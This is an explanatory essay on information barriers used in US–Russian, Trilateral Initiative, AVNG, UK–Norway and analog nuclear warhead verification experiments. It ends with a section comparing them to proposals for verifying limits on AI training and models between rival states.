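# Information barriers from nuclear arms-control verification as a model for AI verification

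## How an information barrier works: the US–Russian plutonium measurements

An information barrier is a measuring system that examines a secret object and shows an inspector only a type of answer agreed in advance, usually a green or red light. Weapons laboratories in the United States and Russia developed such systems from the late 1990s so that outsiders could check plutonium from dismantled warheads without learning how the warheads worked. Researchers have since proposed the same idea for AI, where rivals might accept limits on training and using models but would not let an inspector read the models or the data.

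The host, the party under inspection, declares that a sealed container holds plutonium from a weapon. An inspector would ordinarily confirm this by putting a radiation detector next to the container, because plutonium emits neutrons and gamma rays that identify it. But the readings also reveal much more about the contents. In *Russian and US technology development in support of nuclear warhead and material*, Bukharin quotes US laboratory experts who say that a gamma-ray spectrum can reveal a lower limit on the plutonium's mass, the time since it was last purified, and the rough thickness of whatever surrounds it. In the late 1990s, experts from the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear material worldwide, reviewed every measuring method they could identify. According to Shea's *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001), they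 concluded that each method could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data.

An information barrier lets the equipment make the full measurement but hides the data, showing the inspector only a light that indicates the result. The barrier includes hardware, software and procedures, down to the metal detectors that stop visitors from carrying electronics into the room. The host must be sure that no secret can get out, and checks this through certification. The inspector must be sure that the light accurately reflects the object in the container, and checks this through authentication. *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* (White, 2012) uses the two terms in this sense and adds that simple, open designs make both checks easier. Both are necessary, because a locked box with a green lamp on top would keep every secret but give the inspector no evidence about the object.

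In *Information Barriers*, Close, MacArthur and Nicholas prefer to measure as accurately as possible and protect the data afterwards. They reject the seemingly simpler option of a detector too imprecise to reveal anything, because imprecise measurements produce more wrong answers.

### Attributes, templates and a forerunner

The light can show whether an object has an attribute, which is a property both sides agree to test, or whether it matches a template, which is a stored measurement of an object both sides accept as genuine. Most attributes have a public threshold, such as "more than 500 grams of plutonium", against which the system compares the secret measurement. The US Pantex plant already used templates for its own records, and Bukharin reports that they were very effective at confirming a component's type. But someone has to vouch for the original object, and the template is itself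 a weapon secret that must be protected between inspections. Attributes avoid both problems, and US work concentrated on them from 1999.

*Attributes and Thresholds in Measurements for Transparency Initiatives* (Johnson, 2000) gives four criteria for a good attribute: it helps to distinguish admissible objects from others, a detector can measure it in reasonable time, negotiators can discuss it without revealing a secret, and measuring it exposes as little other information as possible. Gallium looked promising because manufacturers are publicly known to add it to plutonium metal as a stabiliser. But trial measurements showed no unambiguous trace of gallium even in pieces known to contain it, so the team dropped it as an attribute.

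The concept is older than the name. In the early 1980s six countries with gas centrifuge technology, which enriches uranium, wanted inspectors to check their plants without learning commercial secrets. The result was the Cascade Header Enrichment Monitor, an instrument that measures the gas in a pipe outside the centrifuge hall. It reports that low-enriched uranium is "confirmed" or "not confirmed", or that the pipe appears to be empty, and then erases its data. Close and colleagues describe its two settings: "show", which displays all readings on the screen for calibration away from the plant, and "hide", which is used for real inspections.

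Later systems kept both settings and called them open mode and secure mode. In open mode, the operators measure a non-secret object and everyone sees all the readings. In secure mode, they disconnect the monitors and close the barrier, and lights show only the yes/no answers. An inspector who has watched the system measure known plutonium correctly in open mode has some reason to trust its answers in secure mode.

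### The demonstration at Los Alamos

The United States was helping Russia build a store at Mayak for up to 34 tons of weapon-grade plutonium, and the US Congress wanted assurance that the plutonium came from dismantled weapons. But Russia classified its composition and mass. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)*, a 2001 paper by Avens, Doyle and Mullen, describes how a team from several US laboratories responded by building an attribute measurement system. The team invited a Russian delegation to the Los Alamos weapons laboratory to watch the system measure a pit, the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon.

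The demonstration took place in August 2000. *Results of Gamma-Ray Measurements from a Recent Demonstration for Russian Technical Experts* dates it to August 2001, but that is almost certainly a mistake. Avens, Doyle and Mullen give 16 August 2000, White gives 14–17 August 2000, and Johnson described the preparations at a conference in July 2000.

The container sat in a neutron multiplicity counter, a chamber surrounded by eight slabs of detector tubes that registers neutrons and how they bunch together in time. Germanium detectors recorded the gamma rays. A tungsten iris in front of them opened or closed to keep the count rate steady for any source, because the best distance and count rate for a given object would have hinted at its size.

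Each detector fed its own analyser, a small computer running MS-DOS from a floppy-sized program in read-only memory. The analysers looked only at narrow slices of the gamma-ray spectrum. This follows the principle, given by MacArthur in *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers*, that the best way to protect data is never to acquire them.

The results then went to another small computer, the computational block, which combined them where necessary and compared them with the thresholds. Calculating the plutonium's mass, for example, required both the neutron and gamma-ray results. The neutron counter measures spontaneous fission, which in this kind of plutonium comes mostly from one isotope, plutonium-240. Only the gamma-ray reading gives that isotope's share of the total. If the counter finds 60 grams of plutonium-240 and the share is 6 percent, the container holds a kilogram of plutonium.

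The computational block sent out only a yes or no for each of the six attributes. Each answer crossed the data barrier, a connection that lets through only permitted signals, and lit a red or green light. Getting all six answers took about an hour.

| Attribute | Threshold | What the system measured |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of plutonium | Characteristic gamma-ray peaks at least five standard deviations above background | Peaks near 345, 646 and 659 keV (kilo-electronvolts, a unit of energy) |
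| Isotopic ratio | Plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1 | Gamma rays between 630 and 670 keV |
| Mass | Above 500 g | Neutrons from fission, combined with the isotopic ratio |
| Age | Last chemical separation before 1 January 1997 | Americium-241, which builds up as plutonium-241 decays |
| Absence of oxide | Oxide counts as present only if a neutron ratio, alpha, exceeds 0.5 and a peak appears at 871 keV | Neutrons and gamma rays that arise when alpha particles strike light elements such as oxygen |
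| Symmetry | No detector bank more than 15 percent from the average of all eight | Neutron counts around the container |

The team chose these numbers for political as well as technical reasons. The 500 grams came from an unclassified US statement that every American plutonium pit contains at least that much. The date came from a US–Russian agreement that kept plutonium produced since the start of 1997 out of weapons. The US definition of weapons-grade plutonium was public but the Russian one was secret, so the team set the threshold for the isotopic ratio at 0.1, a value based on neither definition. Johnson notes that 0.1 was also far enough from the ratios for US weapons-grade plutonium and reactor-grade plutonium (about 0.25) to allow for measurement error, which could be perhaps 10 percent in the time available. A threshold close to either ratio would sometimes have rejected valid items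 or accepted invalid ones.

A separate device, the security watchdog, supplied power to all the other equipment and monitored the enclosures. If anyone breached the barrier in secure mode, the watchdog cut the power, which erased the secret readings because they were held only in volatile memory. Keeping the watchdog separate from the measuring equipment also helps the inspector, as Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001) explain for a closely related design in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*. In that design, the measuring computers receive only power from the watchdog, so they cannot detect which mode is on. A hidden program meant to behave well only in open mode would therefore have little information about when to do so.

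The demonstration ran in eight steps:

1. The US team started the system after the first Russian visitors had arrived.
2. It measured background radiation, calibrated the energy scale and checked the neutron counter.
3. In open mode it measured two non-secret samples: a lopsided array of fuel-grade plutonium plates, rich in plutonium-240, and 1.5 kg of plutonium oxide.
4. It switched to secure mode and measured the weapon component.
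5. It measured one of the earlier samples again in secure mode. The Russians chose the oxide.
6. It showed that the watchdog shut the system down when someone tried to breach the barrier.
7. It switched everything off.
8. The visitors came up to the equipment, examined it and questioned the experts.

The third and fifth steps were the most persuasive. Both samples should fail at least one test and turn a light red, and a system that never showed a red light would not be convincing. Repeating the oxide measurement let the visitors compare the lights in secure mode with readings they had already seen.

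The pit showed the declared characteristics, and the system released no classified information. White adds that the United States had certified the system for use at the American site and documented it "as if it was to be authenticated" by Russia. The system had therefore met the host's requirement in a test on a real weapon component. The Russians had seen much that might support authentication, but they had not authenticated the system.

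Secrecy also made faults harder to diagnose. Langner and colleagues report that this system and an earlier prototype developed intermittent faults in secure mode that did not occur in open mode. Without diagnostic readings, the engineers spent much time looking for the causes. The paper suggests giving the host private access to error codes through a separate data barrier, so that the inspector need not fear tampering.

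### The Trilateral Initiative and AVNG

The earlier prototype belonged to the Trilateral Initiative, an effort by the United States, Russia and the IAEA between 1996 and 2002. The initiative aimed to create a system that would let the two countries place plutonium from their weapons programmes under permanent IAEA monitoring while the material was still in classified form. Converting it all to unclassified forms first could have taken decades.

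*The Trilateral Initiative*, by Shea, who headed the IAEA office for the project, describes four levels of ambition that the parties considered. These ranged from the lowest, which covered only non-secret material, to the highest, which would have followed warheads from the moment they came off their missiles. The parties chose the second level, which accepted secret forms of plutonium without trying to establish that these were warheads or parts of warheads. This required only three attributes: the presence of plutonium, an isotopic ratio below 0.1 and a mass above a threshold to be set for each facility.

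The initiative ended in 2002, with a model agreement nearly complete. Shea attributes its end to the new Bush and Putin administrations. The two governments officially declared the work complete, and the final report found "no technical problem" that would keep the IAEA from such a mission. That finding is generous, because Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, lists authentication of the equipment among the questions still open when the work stopped.

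US and Russian laboratories continued the work without the IAEA. With American funding, the Russian weapons institute VNIIEF built a system called AVNG at Sarov. It used the initiative's three attributes, with a mass threshold of 2 kg. American designs had put the electronics in shielded cabinets, whereas AVNG occupied a shielded room. It also relied more on software to control access to information, according to *AVNG* (Smith and MacArthur, 2019). Russia certified it for use at the site.

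*AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, describes a three-day demonstration in June 2009. The American observers never entered the room with the plutonium. They sat in a conference room in an open area, followed the work by telephone and watched each morning's video in the afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they handed over unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for them on screen. They also asked the operators to smile and wave at given moments, and once they chose which source would be measured next.

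The operators measured three plutonium sources and an "imitator", which gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. The lights shown below are derived from the thresholds. Kondratov and colleagues report that every measurement gave the correct pattern of lights.

| Source | When and how | Plutonium present | Ratio below 0.1 | Mass above 2 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg, ratio 0.07 | Days 1 and 2, open mode | Green | Green | Red |
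| 3.5 kg, ratio 0.07 | Day 1, open mode | Green | Green | Green |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.25 | Days 2 and 3, open mode; day 3, secure mode | Green | Red | Red |
| Imitator | Day 2, open mode | Red | – | – |

The third source, used for the secure measurement, was unclassified. Grooves in the containers marked the contents as unclassified, so the operators filled in a groove to make AVNG treat this source as secret. They also opened the electronics room while the system was in secure mode, opened the neutron counter during a run, pressed the emergency stop and switched off the circuit breaker. The system shut down as designed each time.

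*Reference Material Manufacture and Certification for the AVNG*, by Livke, Hauck and colleagues, lists a fourth source with a certified mass of 2.006 kg and a ratio of 0.107. Both values were almost at the thresholds, so this source would have been the hardest case. It does not appear in the day-by-day account of the demonstration, although the builders had tested the thresholds before the Americans watched the system work.

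No treaty inspection ever used AVNG or the Los Alamos system. Mayhew states that the Trilateral Initiative was never implemented and that the IAEA would still have to authenticate AVNG before relying on it. *Technical Statement of Work for the Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier* (MacArthur, Fillmore and colleagues, 2001) specified a version with four attributes for the Mayak store, but this was only a plan. Close and colleagues also described a plan, in which inspectors would measure agreed attributes under the agreement on plutonium production. Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues, in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, note that START and New START, the US–Russian treaties on strategic weapons, used radiation detectors to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear, but never to measure a warhead. The IAEA did approve the more modest centrifuge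 monitor for real inspections.

### What the thresholds give away

Whether a container passes depends partly on where the mass threshold is set. Suppose a container holds 1.2 kg of plutonium with an isotopic ratio of 0.06. It would pass the ratio test at both Los Alamos and Sarov. It would also pass the mass test at Los Alamos, where the threshold was 500 g, but fail it at Sarov, where the threshold was 2 kg. A red light therefore does not necessarily mean that the host has cheated, because the negotiators may have set the threshold with other containers in mind.

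Setting the threshold low avoids such false alarms, but Göttsche and Kirchner (2014) point out in *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes* that a threshold far from the true value no longer distinguishes warheads from other objects. They would like thresholds as close to the true values as possible. However, an inspector could use a close threshold to estimate the true value, which the host wants to hide.

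Both sides also have to fix the threshold before the first measurement, because an inspector who could reset it between runs could work out the approximate mass. Suppose the inspector knows only that the mass lies between 0 and 4 kg. For the invented container, a first run at 2 kg gives red, so the mass is below 2 kg. A run at 1 kg gives green. Runs at 1.5 and 1.25 kg give red, at 1.125 and 1.1875 kg green, and at about 1.219 and 1.203 kg red. Each run halves the range, so after eight runs the inspector has narrowed it to about 16 g, between 1.1875 and 1.203 kg. In practice, measurement error would make the last steps less reliable, but the inspector would still learn the approximate mass, even though the data barrier worked perfectly in every run. AVNG's specification prevents this by keeping the software in memory that nobody can rewrite and giving the operator only switches that select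 the type of measurement.

Even a fixed threshold can leak some information about the secret. Ideally, Reinhardt and colleagues write, p(X | Y) = p(X), meaning that seeing the answer Y leaves the inspector's beliefs about the secret X unchanged. This requires the secret and the answer to be statistically independent, which they rarely are, since both come from the same object. They therefore propose to calculate, in bits, the most that any inspector could learn from an answer, whatever that inspector believed beforehand. In their simulated example, the host hides which of two isotopes an object contains, a secret of at most one bit. One barrier design, which showed only "valid" or "invalid", could leak nearly 0.8 bits when it accepted a wide range of readings. With a narrow range, it leaked very little and still gave the inspector useful information about whether the object was legitimate.

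### What a green light proves

A green light means that the measured result is consistent with the host's declaration, if the electronics work as claimed, which is hard for an inspector to establish. It does not mean that the object is a warhead. Johnson compares the reasoning to calling something a duck if it looks, walks and quacks like one. Each added attribute rules out some objects that are not warheads, but a symmetrical lump of old weapons-grade metal heavier than 500 g would pass all six tests at Los Alamos even if it had never been inside a weapon.

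The gap is wider with three attributes, as the Sarov demonstration happened to show. The 3.5 kg source that turned all three lights green was a can of plutonium oxide powder, which the Mayak plant had made from the spent fuel of power reactors, according to Livke and colleagues. AVNG's three results were correct, but the material had never been in a warhead.

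## The UK–Norway barrier and the problem of trusting electronics

The observers at Los Alamos and Sarov had to take much of the electronics on trust. From 2007 the United Kingdom and Norway worked on that problem by designing a barrier together. The project grew out of a 2005 British offer to work on verification with any interested member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that had no nuclear weapons. Plant (2019), in *The Disarmament Laboratory*, explains the offer partly by domestic politics, since the Labour government was preparing to keep the country's nuclear weapons and wanted to show sceptics in its own party that it was also working on disarmament.

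A leak to Norway would have been more serious than a leak between the United States and Russia, which both already knew how to build warheads. The NPT forbids Britain to help Norway acquire nuclear weapons and forbids Norway to seek such help. The partners therefore exchanged no weapon-design information at any stage. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) reports that no nuclear-weapon state had previously tried to do such verification research with a state without nuclear weapons.

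### A barrier that both sides designed

Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment built one prototype, and two Norwegian institutes built another from the same design. A germanium detector sends gamma-ray energies to a battery-powered electronic unit, which lights a green or red lamp and then deletes the data. Joint design gives the inspector another reason to trust the lamp, because the inspector's own engineers helped choose the parts and write the analysis.

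The developed version checks for plutonium and tests whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeds an agreed threshold. This is the inverse of the ratio used at Los Alamos and Sarov. The unit has no mass threshold, so a small piece of similar plutonium would pass too.

The engineers used standard commercial parts to keep the unit cheap and make unauthorised changes easier to find. The parts sit in modules, and before a measurement the inspector can ask the host to swap any module, then take the removed one away and examine it thoroughly. After a measurement the inspector can examine every module except the one that processed the data. This exception is serious because altering that module could do the most harm.

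The team also wrote the software twice, once in Ada and once in assembly language, to learn which version was easier to authenticate, as Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes. Both versions perform the same calculation. Ada is a high-level language that a compiler translates into machine code, while assembly language is much closer to machine code.

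The tests moved slowly towards using real plutonium. In a 2009 exercise both prototypes identified cobalt-60, a radioactive stand-in for the plutonium in a mock weapon. By the 2010 NPT conference the unit could still perform only parts of the plutonium analysis, and only on surrogates. In autumn 2012 the team measured real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, in samples of several hundred grams with various isotopic ratios, as inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, observed. The team then improved the analysis and in 2014 tested it on internationally recognised reference samples. Norway and the United Kingdom used the results to estimate how often the unit would show a false green or a false red in a laboratory, but their 2015 paper does not give the rates.

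Later Norwegian work found weaknesses in the method. Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier*, reanalysed data from the project and found discrepancies in how the software fits gamma-ray peaks. They also concluded that its designers had paid too little attention to background radiation. Syed, Hustveit and colleagues (2021), in *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies*, applied the method to used reactor fuel. The results agreed well with an established analysis program, with some discrepancies caused partly by other radioactive substances in the fuel. These problems concern the physics and the calculation, so they would remain even if nobody had tampered with the unit.

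### The 2010 exercise

In December 2010 the partners held a role-play exercise at an Atomic Weapons Establishment site to examine how a barrier would fit into an inspection. British staff played the host, an invented nuclear-weapon state called Torland, and Norwegians played inspectors from Luvania, an invented state without nuclear weapons. The inspectors had to get to know a storage building and its containers, consider how to seal them, and plan how to use a radiation detector with an information barrier.

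The host gave the inspectors no building plans and would not discuss how the container was made. It also described the building's purpose so ambiguously that the two sides misunderstood each other. The inspectors could not judge whether the seals or the detector would work without details of the container, and they knew too little about the building to rule out that the host might fake the measurement. Fire and explosives rules reduced their time and hindered communication, and they left without a suitable inspection strategy.

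The organisers had told the host to put security first and to respond to requests rather than volunteer help, so a more cooperative host might have produced a better result. The inspectors also needed to know what was around the device, so even a perfectly trustworthy device would not have solved their problem. Norway and the United Kingdom suggest that states could exchange some less dangerous secrets, such as details of a building's physical protection, and change their security arrangements to compensate.

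### Who touched the device last

Specialists often call the inspector's difficulty the "authentication problem", according to *Information barriers and authentication* (MacArthur and Wolford, 2001). It is harder at weapons sites because the host usually supplies the equipment. *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (Seager, 2007) contrasts this with older arms treaties, under which inspectors brought their own instruments. *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* (Luke, 2010) explains that the host supplies the equipment because the host has to meet safety and security rules unrelated to the treaty.

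The inspector wants to examine the host's device before using it. But the inspector could use that examination to add a way to carry secrets out, so the host wants to examine the device again. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) observe in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that each side wants to be the last to examine the device in private.

Even a long private inspection may not be enough to verify a chip. Integrated circuits can contain millions of components about 50 nanometres across, according to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026). X-ray imaging cannot resolve structures that small, so an inspector holding the chip still cannot prove that it contains no extra circuitry.

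MacArthur, Hauck and Thron find it somewhat reassuring that most treaties are reciprocal. A host that abuses its position will be the inspector on the next visit, and either side can veto the equipment. However, they set aside the case of a state that is not committed to the agreement, which is when an inspector most needs authentication.

### Joint work, testing and random selection

*AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) describes several partial remedies that AVNG's builders combined. AVNG had two computers. The control computer received signals showing whether the container was marked as secret and whether the doors were closed. Data could pass only from the measuring computer to the control computer, so the measuring computer received none of these signals and performed the same operations in open and secure mode. The custom electronics consisted of commercial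 modules, each with a well-defined function. American specialists had followed the design closely enough to recognise every component at the demonstration.

The plutonium sources also had a documented history. A Russian institute measured them with three methods, sent the data to the United States for checking, and sealed the containers. The demonstration included a check of the seals.

But Russian staff made the sources and ran AVNG, so they knew which source they were measuring even when the Americans had chosen it. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron consider this a general problem, because they find it hard to imagine how an inspector could place a known plutonium source in the device without the host knowing. Luke considers joint measurements on known plutonium less than ideal for authentication, though they provide some confidence. Thron and colleagues also expect many layers of evidence but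 no absolute confidence.

Random selection addresses the dispute over who gets the last look at the device. The two sides develop the device jointly, and the host certifies several identical copies. The inspector then picks one copy for the measurement and takes one or more others home to examine in any way, even destructively. The host never has to let the inspector open the copy that will measure the secret object, and cannot know in advance which copy that will be.

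The benefit depends on the number of copies. Suppose the host supplies ten and has altered five. An inspector who uses one and takes another home has a 28 percent chance of using an altered copy and examining a sound one (5/10 × 5/9). If the inspector takes five home, the host does best to alter only one, and the host's chance of success falls to 10 percent. These figures assume that the examination always finds an alteration, which is doubtful for modern chips. Both sides also have to guard the copies continuously, and MacArthur and colleagues warn that the procedure can become cumbersome and expensive.

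Kowitt and colleagues describe the reverse arrangement, which protects the host. The inspector supplies *n* copies, the host takes apart all but two, and the two sides use the remaining pair interchangeably. They give the probability of an undetected substitution as 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)], or about 2 percent for ten copies, which is the probability that the remaining pair are the two altered copies. A single altered copy among ten would have a 20 percent chance of escaping disassembly, and comparing the pair's results would not necessarily expose a hidden leak.

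### Simpler computers

Another approach is to make the device simple enough to examine. TRIS, which Sandia National Laboratories in the United States developed in 2000 and 2001, compared warheads and components with templates. It used a single-purpose "trusted processor", a sealed box containing two simple card computers connected by an optical link. One analysed the secret gamma-ray data, and the other handled the keypad and display. Neither kept data after the power went off.

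The box was a welded steel case. An inspector could scan an earlier version in about ten minutes with eddy currents, small electric currents induced in the metal, and compare the result with a previous scan. Seager reports that such comparisons reveal holes invisible to the eye. To check the firmware, the inspector entered a key and the processor calculated a hash, a short fingerprint of the code. The hash had to match one from an identical processor with firmware known to be correct. TRIS also protected its templates against substitution. Host and inspector each contributed a random number to the key used to sign a template, and the device checked the signature before every comparison.

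A scan can show that nobody has opened the case since the first scan, but not that the contents were sound when the case was welded shut. The hash tests the firmware, but the processor that calculates it is part of the untrusted hardware. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* starts from TRIS and divides the supply of hardware and firmware between the parties, with the host providing the hardware that processes the secret data.

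CIVET, designed at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the US, also relied on a simple computer that both sides could inspect. NTI's document collection *Information Protection & Information Barriers* includes a 2001 study of CIVET as a trusted processor for "non-intrusive measurements". A 2026 design for auditing AI data centres cites both TRIS and CIVET.

Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser went further in 2019 and proposed using computers from the 1980s, whose chips have fewer and larger components. Kowitt and colleagues accept that this makes the problem easier, but point out that such a computer still runs stored software, which someone has to authenticate.

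Negus, Goss and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Software-Based Information Barrier for Nuclear Arms Control* that old or custom hardware also limits processing ability and restricts where and how the parties can process data. Researchers have not settled the matter. In *Developing an intrinsically secure information barrier for arms control verification*, Padilla, Siefert and colleagues still say that the crux of verification is a barrier that an inspector can authenticate.

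### Measurements that never record the secret

Physical methods try to avoid the problem by making the raw measurement safe to show. In 2014 Glaser and colleagues proposed adapting the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, which proves that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The host secretly preloads an array of detectors with the complement of a genuine warhead's neutron pattern, and the inspected object then adds its own pattern. A genuine warhead brings every detector to the same total, so the inspector sees only a uniform field, while an object that differs leaves an uneven pattern. The inspector randomly assigns the preloaded arrays to the trusted object and the candidate, so a host that preloads an array to suit a fake risks being caught.

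Researchers at MIT developed a different method, which hides the data with a mask of secret composition that the host places in the beam. The detector measures the object and the mask together. MIT News compares this with encrypting two identical messages with the same key, where someone who cannot read the results can still see that they match. An inspector can therefore compare a candidate object with a trusted one without learning the composition of either. *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes R. Scott Kemp and colleagues describing a physical hash that "does not rely on electronics or software".

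The Princeton and MIT methods protect the secret, but electronics still have to count the particles, and the inspector has to believe the count. The early systems also retained an information barrier. Like any template method, both need a trusted object for comparison.

### The analog barrier of 2026

Kowitt and colleagues, from MIT and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, combined a mask with electronics that contain no digital processor or software. They published the design in 2026. New START expired in February of that year.

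Their method sends short pulses of neutrons through an object to a detector about two metres from the source. Faster neutrons arrive earlier, so arrival time indicates energy. Each isotope absorbs neutrons strongly at particular energies, called resonances, so it leaves gaps in the record of arrival times. The full record would reveal much about a warhead, so the circuit counts neutrons only in two time windows that the parties agree on beforehand.

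The circuit works in four steps:

1. After each pulse, a capacitor charges at a constant rate, so its voltage measures the time elapsed.
2. Two comparators switch at set voltages and so open and close the time window.
3. An amplifier passes detector signals while the window is open and shorts them to ground at all other times.
4. A filter selects signals of the size that neutrons produce, and a counter shows their number in binary on a row of lights.

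The circuit has about 500 parts, such as resistors, capacitors and individual transistors, each around a centimetre in size. An inspector can X-ray them, test them or take them apart. Raw detector signals from outside the window reach only the amplifier's 15 parts, so the host can concentrate its search for leaks there. The operators need a digital oscilloscope to set the windows, but they disconnect it before the inspection.

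The lights show actual counts, unlike the lamps at Los Alamos, and these counts could reveal something about the object. The mask that protects against this is a foil of uranium enriched to just under 20 percent, and its thickness would be secret in a real inspection. In a simplified picture, the object and the foil each let through a fraction of the neutrons at the resonance, and the inspector sees only the product of the two fractions. A reading of 0.372 could mean 0.6 for the object and 0.62 for the foil, or 0.5 and 0.744.

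The test used a thin foil of highly enriched uranium (91.7 percent uranium-235) as the genuine object and a plate of depleted uranium, which contains very little uranium-235, as the fake. Plastic in the fake matched the hydrogen in the genuine object's case. The first window, from 54 to 58 microseconds, covered a resonance of uranium-235. The second, from 95 to 105 microseconds, covered no resonance of either uranium isotope and guarded against a fake that absorbs neutrons of all energies. The ratio of the first count rate to the second falls as the amount of uranium-235 in the beam rises.

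| Date and target | Resonance window | Comparison window | Ratio of count rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September, enriched | 326 counts in 720 s | 1,022 counts in 840 s | 0.372 ± 0.024 |
| 2 September, enriched | 707 counts in 1,571 s | 1,182 counts in 960 s | 0.366 ± 0.017 |
| 4 September, enriched | 2,321 counts in 4,424 s | 3,713 counts in 2,645 s | 0.374 ± 0.010 |
| 4 September, depleted | 1,383 counts in 2,207 s | 2,918 counts in 2,243 s | 0.482 ± 0.016 |

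The three enriched measurements agree and together give 0.3720 ± 0.0081. The depleted plate's ratio differs from this by six standard errors, which would happen by chance about once in a billion trials. A conventional digital instrument gave similar ratios, 0.362 and 0.489.

The result excludes 3 September, when the neutron generator was unstable and count rates for identical set-ups varied by more than 15 percent. The team corrected that day's data with a digital instrument and obtained 0.382 ± 0.013 and 0.465 ± 0.019. By the same formula, these values differ by about 3.6 standard errors, which is still clear but much weaker. Kowitt and colleagues propose a second analog counting channel, so that the circuit could measure both windows at once and changes in the generator would cancel out.

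The test used simple, flat objects at opposite extremes of enrichment. The team has not yet measured plutonium or tried to detect a fake with the right material in the wrong shape. The experiment tested whether the comparison works with a foil in place, but did not test how much an inspector could infer despite the foil. More windows would make a fake harder to build, but would also show the inspector more of the record.

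Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still substitute a part during manufacture or shipping. They have not defined how many parts to test, how to establish where the parts came from or how often to repeat the checks. Their analysis also leaves out the detector, its high-voltage supply, the cables and the connection to the neutron generator, any of which could affect the count. They conclude that the circuit is much easier to authenticate than a digital one. The argument is plausible given the number and size of the parts, but they did not have an opposing team try to find an altered part.

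## Proposals to check AI training and models without revealing them

An AI model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers that a training run adjusts on thousands of specialised chips. If two rival states agreed to limit this work, each would have to confirm claims about models it could not see. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives two typical claims: that a host trained a model with fewer than X operations, and that the model scores below Y on a test for a particular risk, such as how much it helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction. A third claim, that a data centre runs only models on an approved list, appears in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group.

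The host would most want to hide the weights, because anyone with a copy can run the model. It would also want to hide the training code, the training data and the text that customers send. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for proving that a commercial service used the model it claims, also protects the model's depth and width, its hidden instructions and its private reasoning. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, adds the state's own secrets to this list. The same chips may serve businesses, intelligence analysts and the armed forces, so an inspector who measured their use could learn how quickly the state can mobilise computing power.

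### Matching the parts

In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) describes an arrangement in which the host runs agreed code on private data and the inspector sees only the result. This would correspond to the lamps at Los Alamos. The other parts of a nuclear barrier also have AI counterparts, shown in the table below. The works named there describe the AI parts, but the pairings with nuclear parts are inferred from what each part does.

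| Nuclear barrier | AI counterpart | Source of the AI part |
|---|---|---|
| Object: a sealed container | Weights, data, code and records of the chips' work | Baker and colleagues |
| Detector: neutron and gamma-ray counters | Logs inside the chips, or outside devices that record network traffic or power | Baker and colleagues |
| Attribute: the mass of plutonium | The number of training operations, or the score on a risk test | Baker and colleagues |
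| Threshold: 500 g | The agreed maximum for either number | Baker and colleagues |
| Template: a stored measurement of an accepted warhead | The hash of a model on the approved list | MIRI for the list; the use of a hash is an inference |
| Display: a green or red lamp | A signed result | Harack; the signature is an inference |
| Certification | The host's check of what the system collected, kept and disclosed | Daley |
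| Authentication | The inspector's check that the result comes from the agreed code and the real model | Inference |

The template is easier to handle in AI, where it can be a hash of the model's weights. Unlike a warhead template, a hash reveals practically nothing secret, and it matches only an exact copy of the weights. But any change to an approved model produces a new hash, so the parties would have to approve every update.

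Computation is harder to detect than plutonium, because a chip's outward signs are much less specific than the neutrons plutonium emits, which its owner cannot stop. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated the largest hidden computation that a record of power use cannot rule out. For Nvidia A100 chips, the worst case was 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. A host that matched the expected energy use could hide at least 0.41 times that capacity. The figure fell to 0.059 only under the tightest restrictions, which included letting the inspector run the declared work again. An inspector therefore needs evidence from inside the data centre, where the host controls the equipment.

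The attributes also differ in how well they indicate danger. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that trained experts can validate nuclear measurements against objective standards, but that AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes in advance. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) also warns that AI capabilities are outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. A count of operations is more objective than a risk score, but Daley points out that more efficient algorithms could let a training run stay under the limit and still produce the kind of model the limit was meant to prevent.

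### What AI researchers took from nuclear verification

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is an early comparison of nuclear and AI verification. Baker reviewed treaties on non-proliferation, arms limits and nuclear tests, and found no known major failure in the strongest verification system of each kind. He concluded that preparation would reduce the foreseeable problems of verifying AI treaties to a level that nuclear arms control had managed. The two preparations were a secure way to inspect AI chips without exposing private data, and a limited first verification system that states could expand quickly when the political will arose.

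The first of these preparations requires the equivalent of an information barrier. But Baker's evidence comes from a wider arms-control record of material accounts, missile inspections, satellites and seismic stations. It includes no use of a barrier on warheads, so it is little guide to whether rivals would trust one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Baker's conclusion and adds that the non-proliferation system took decades to build and still has significant gaps.

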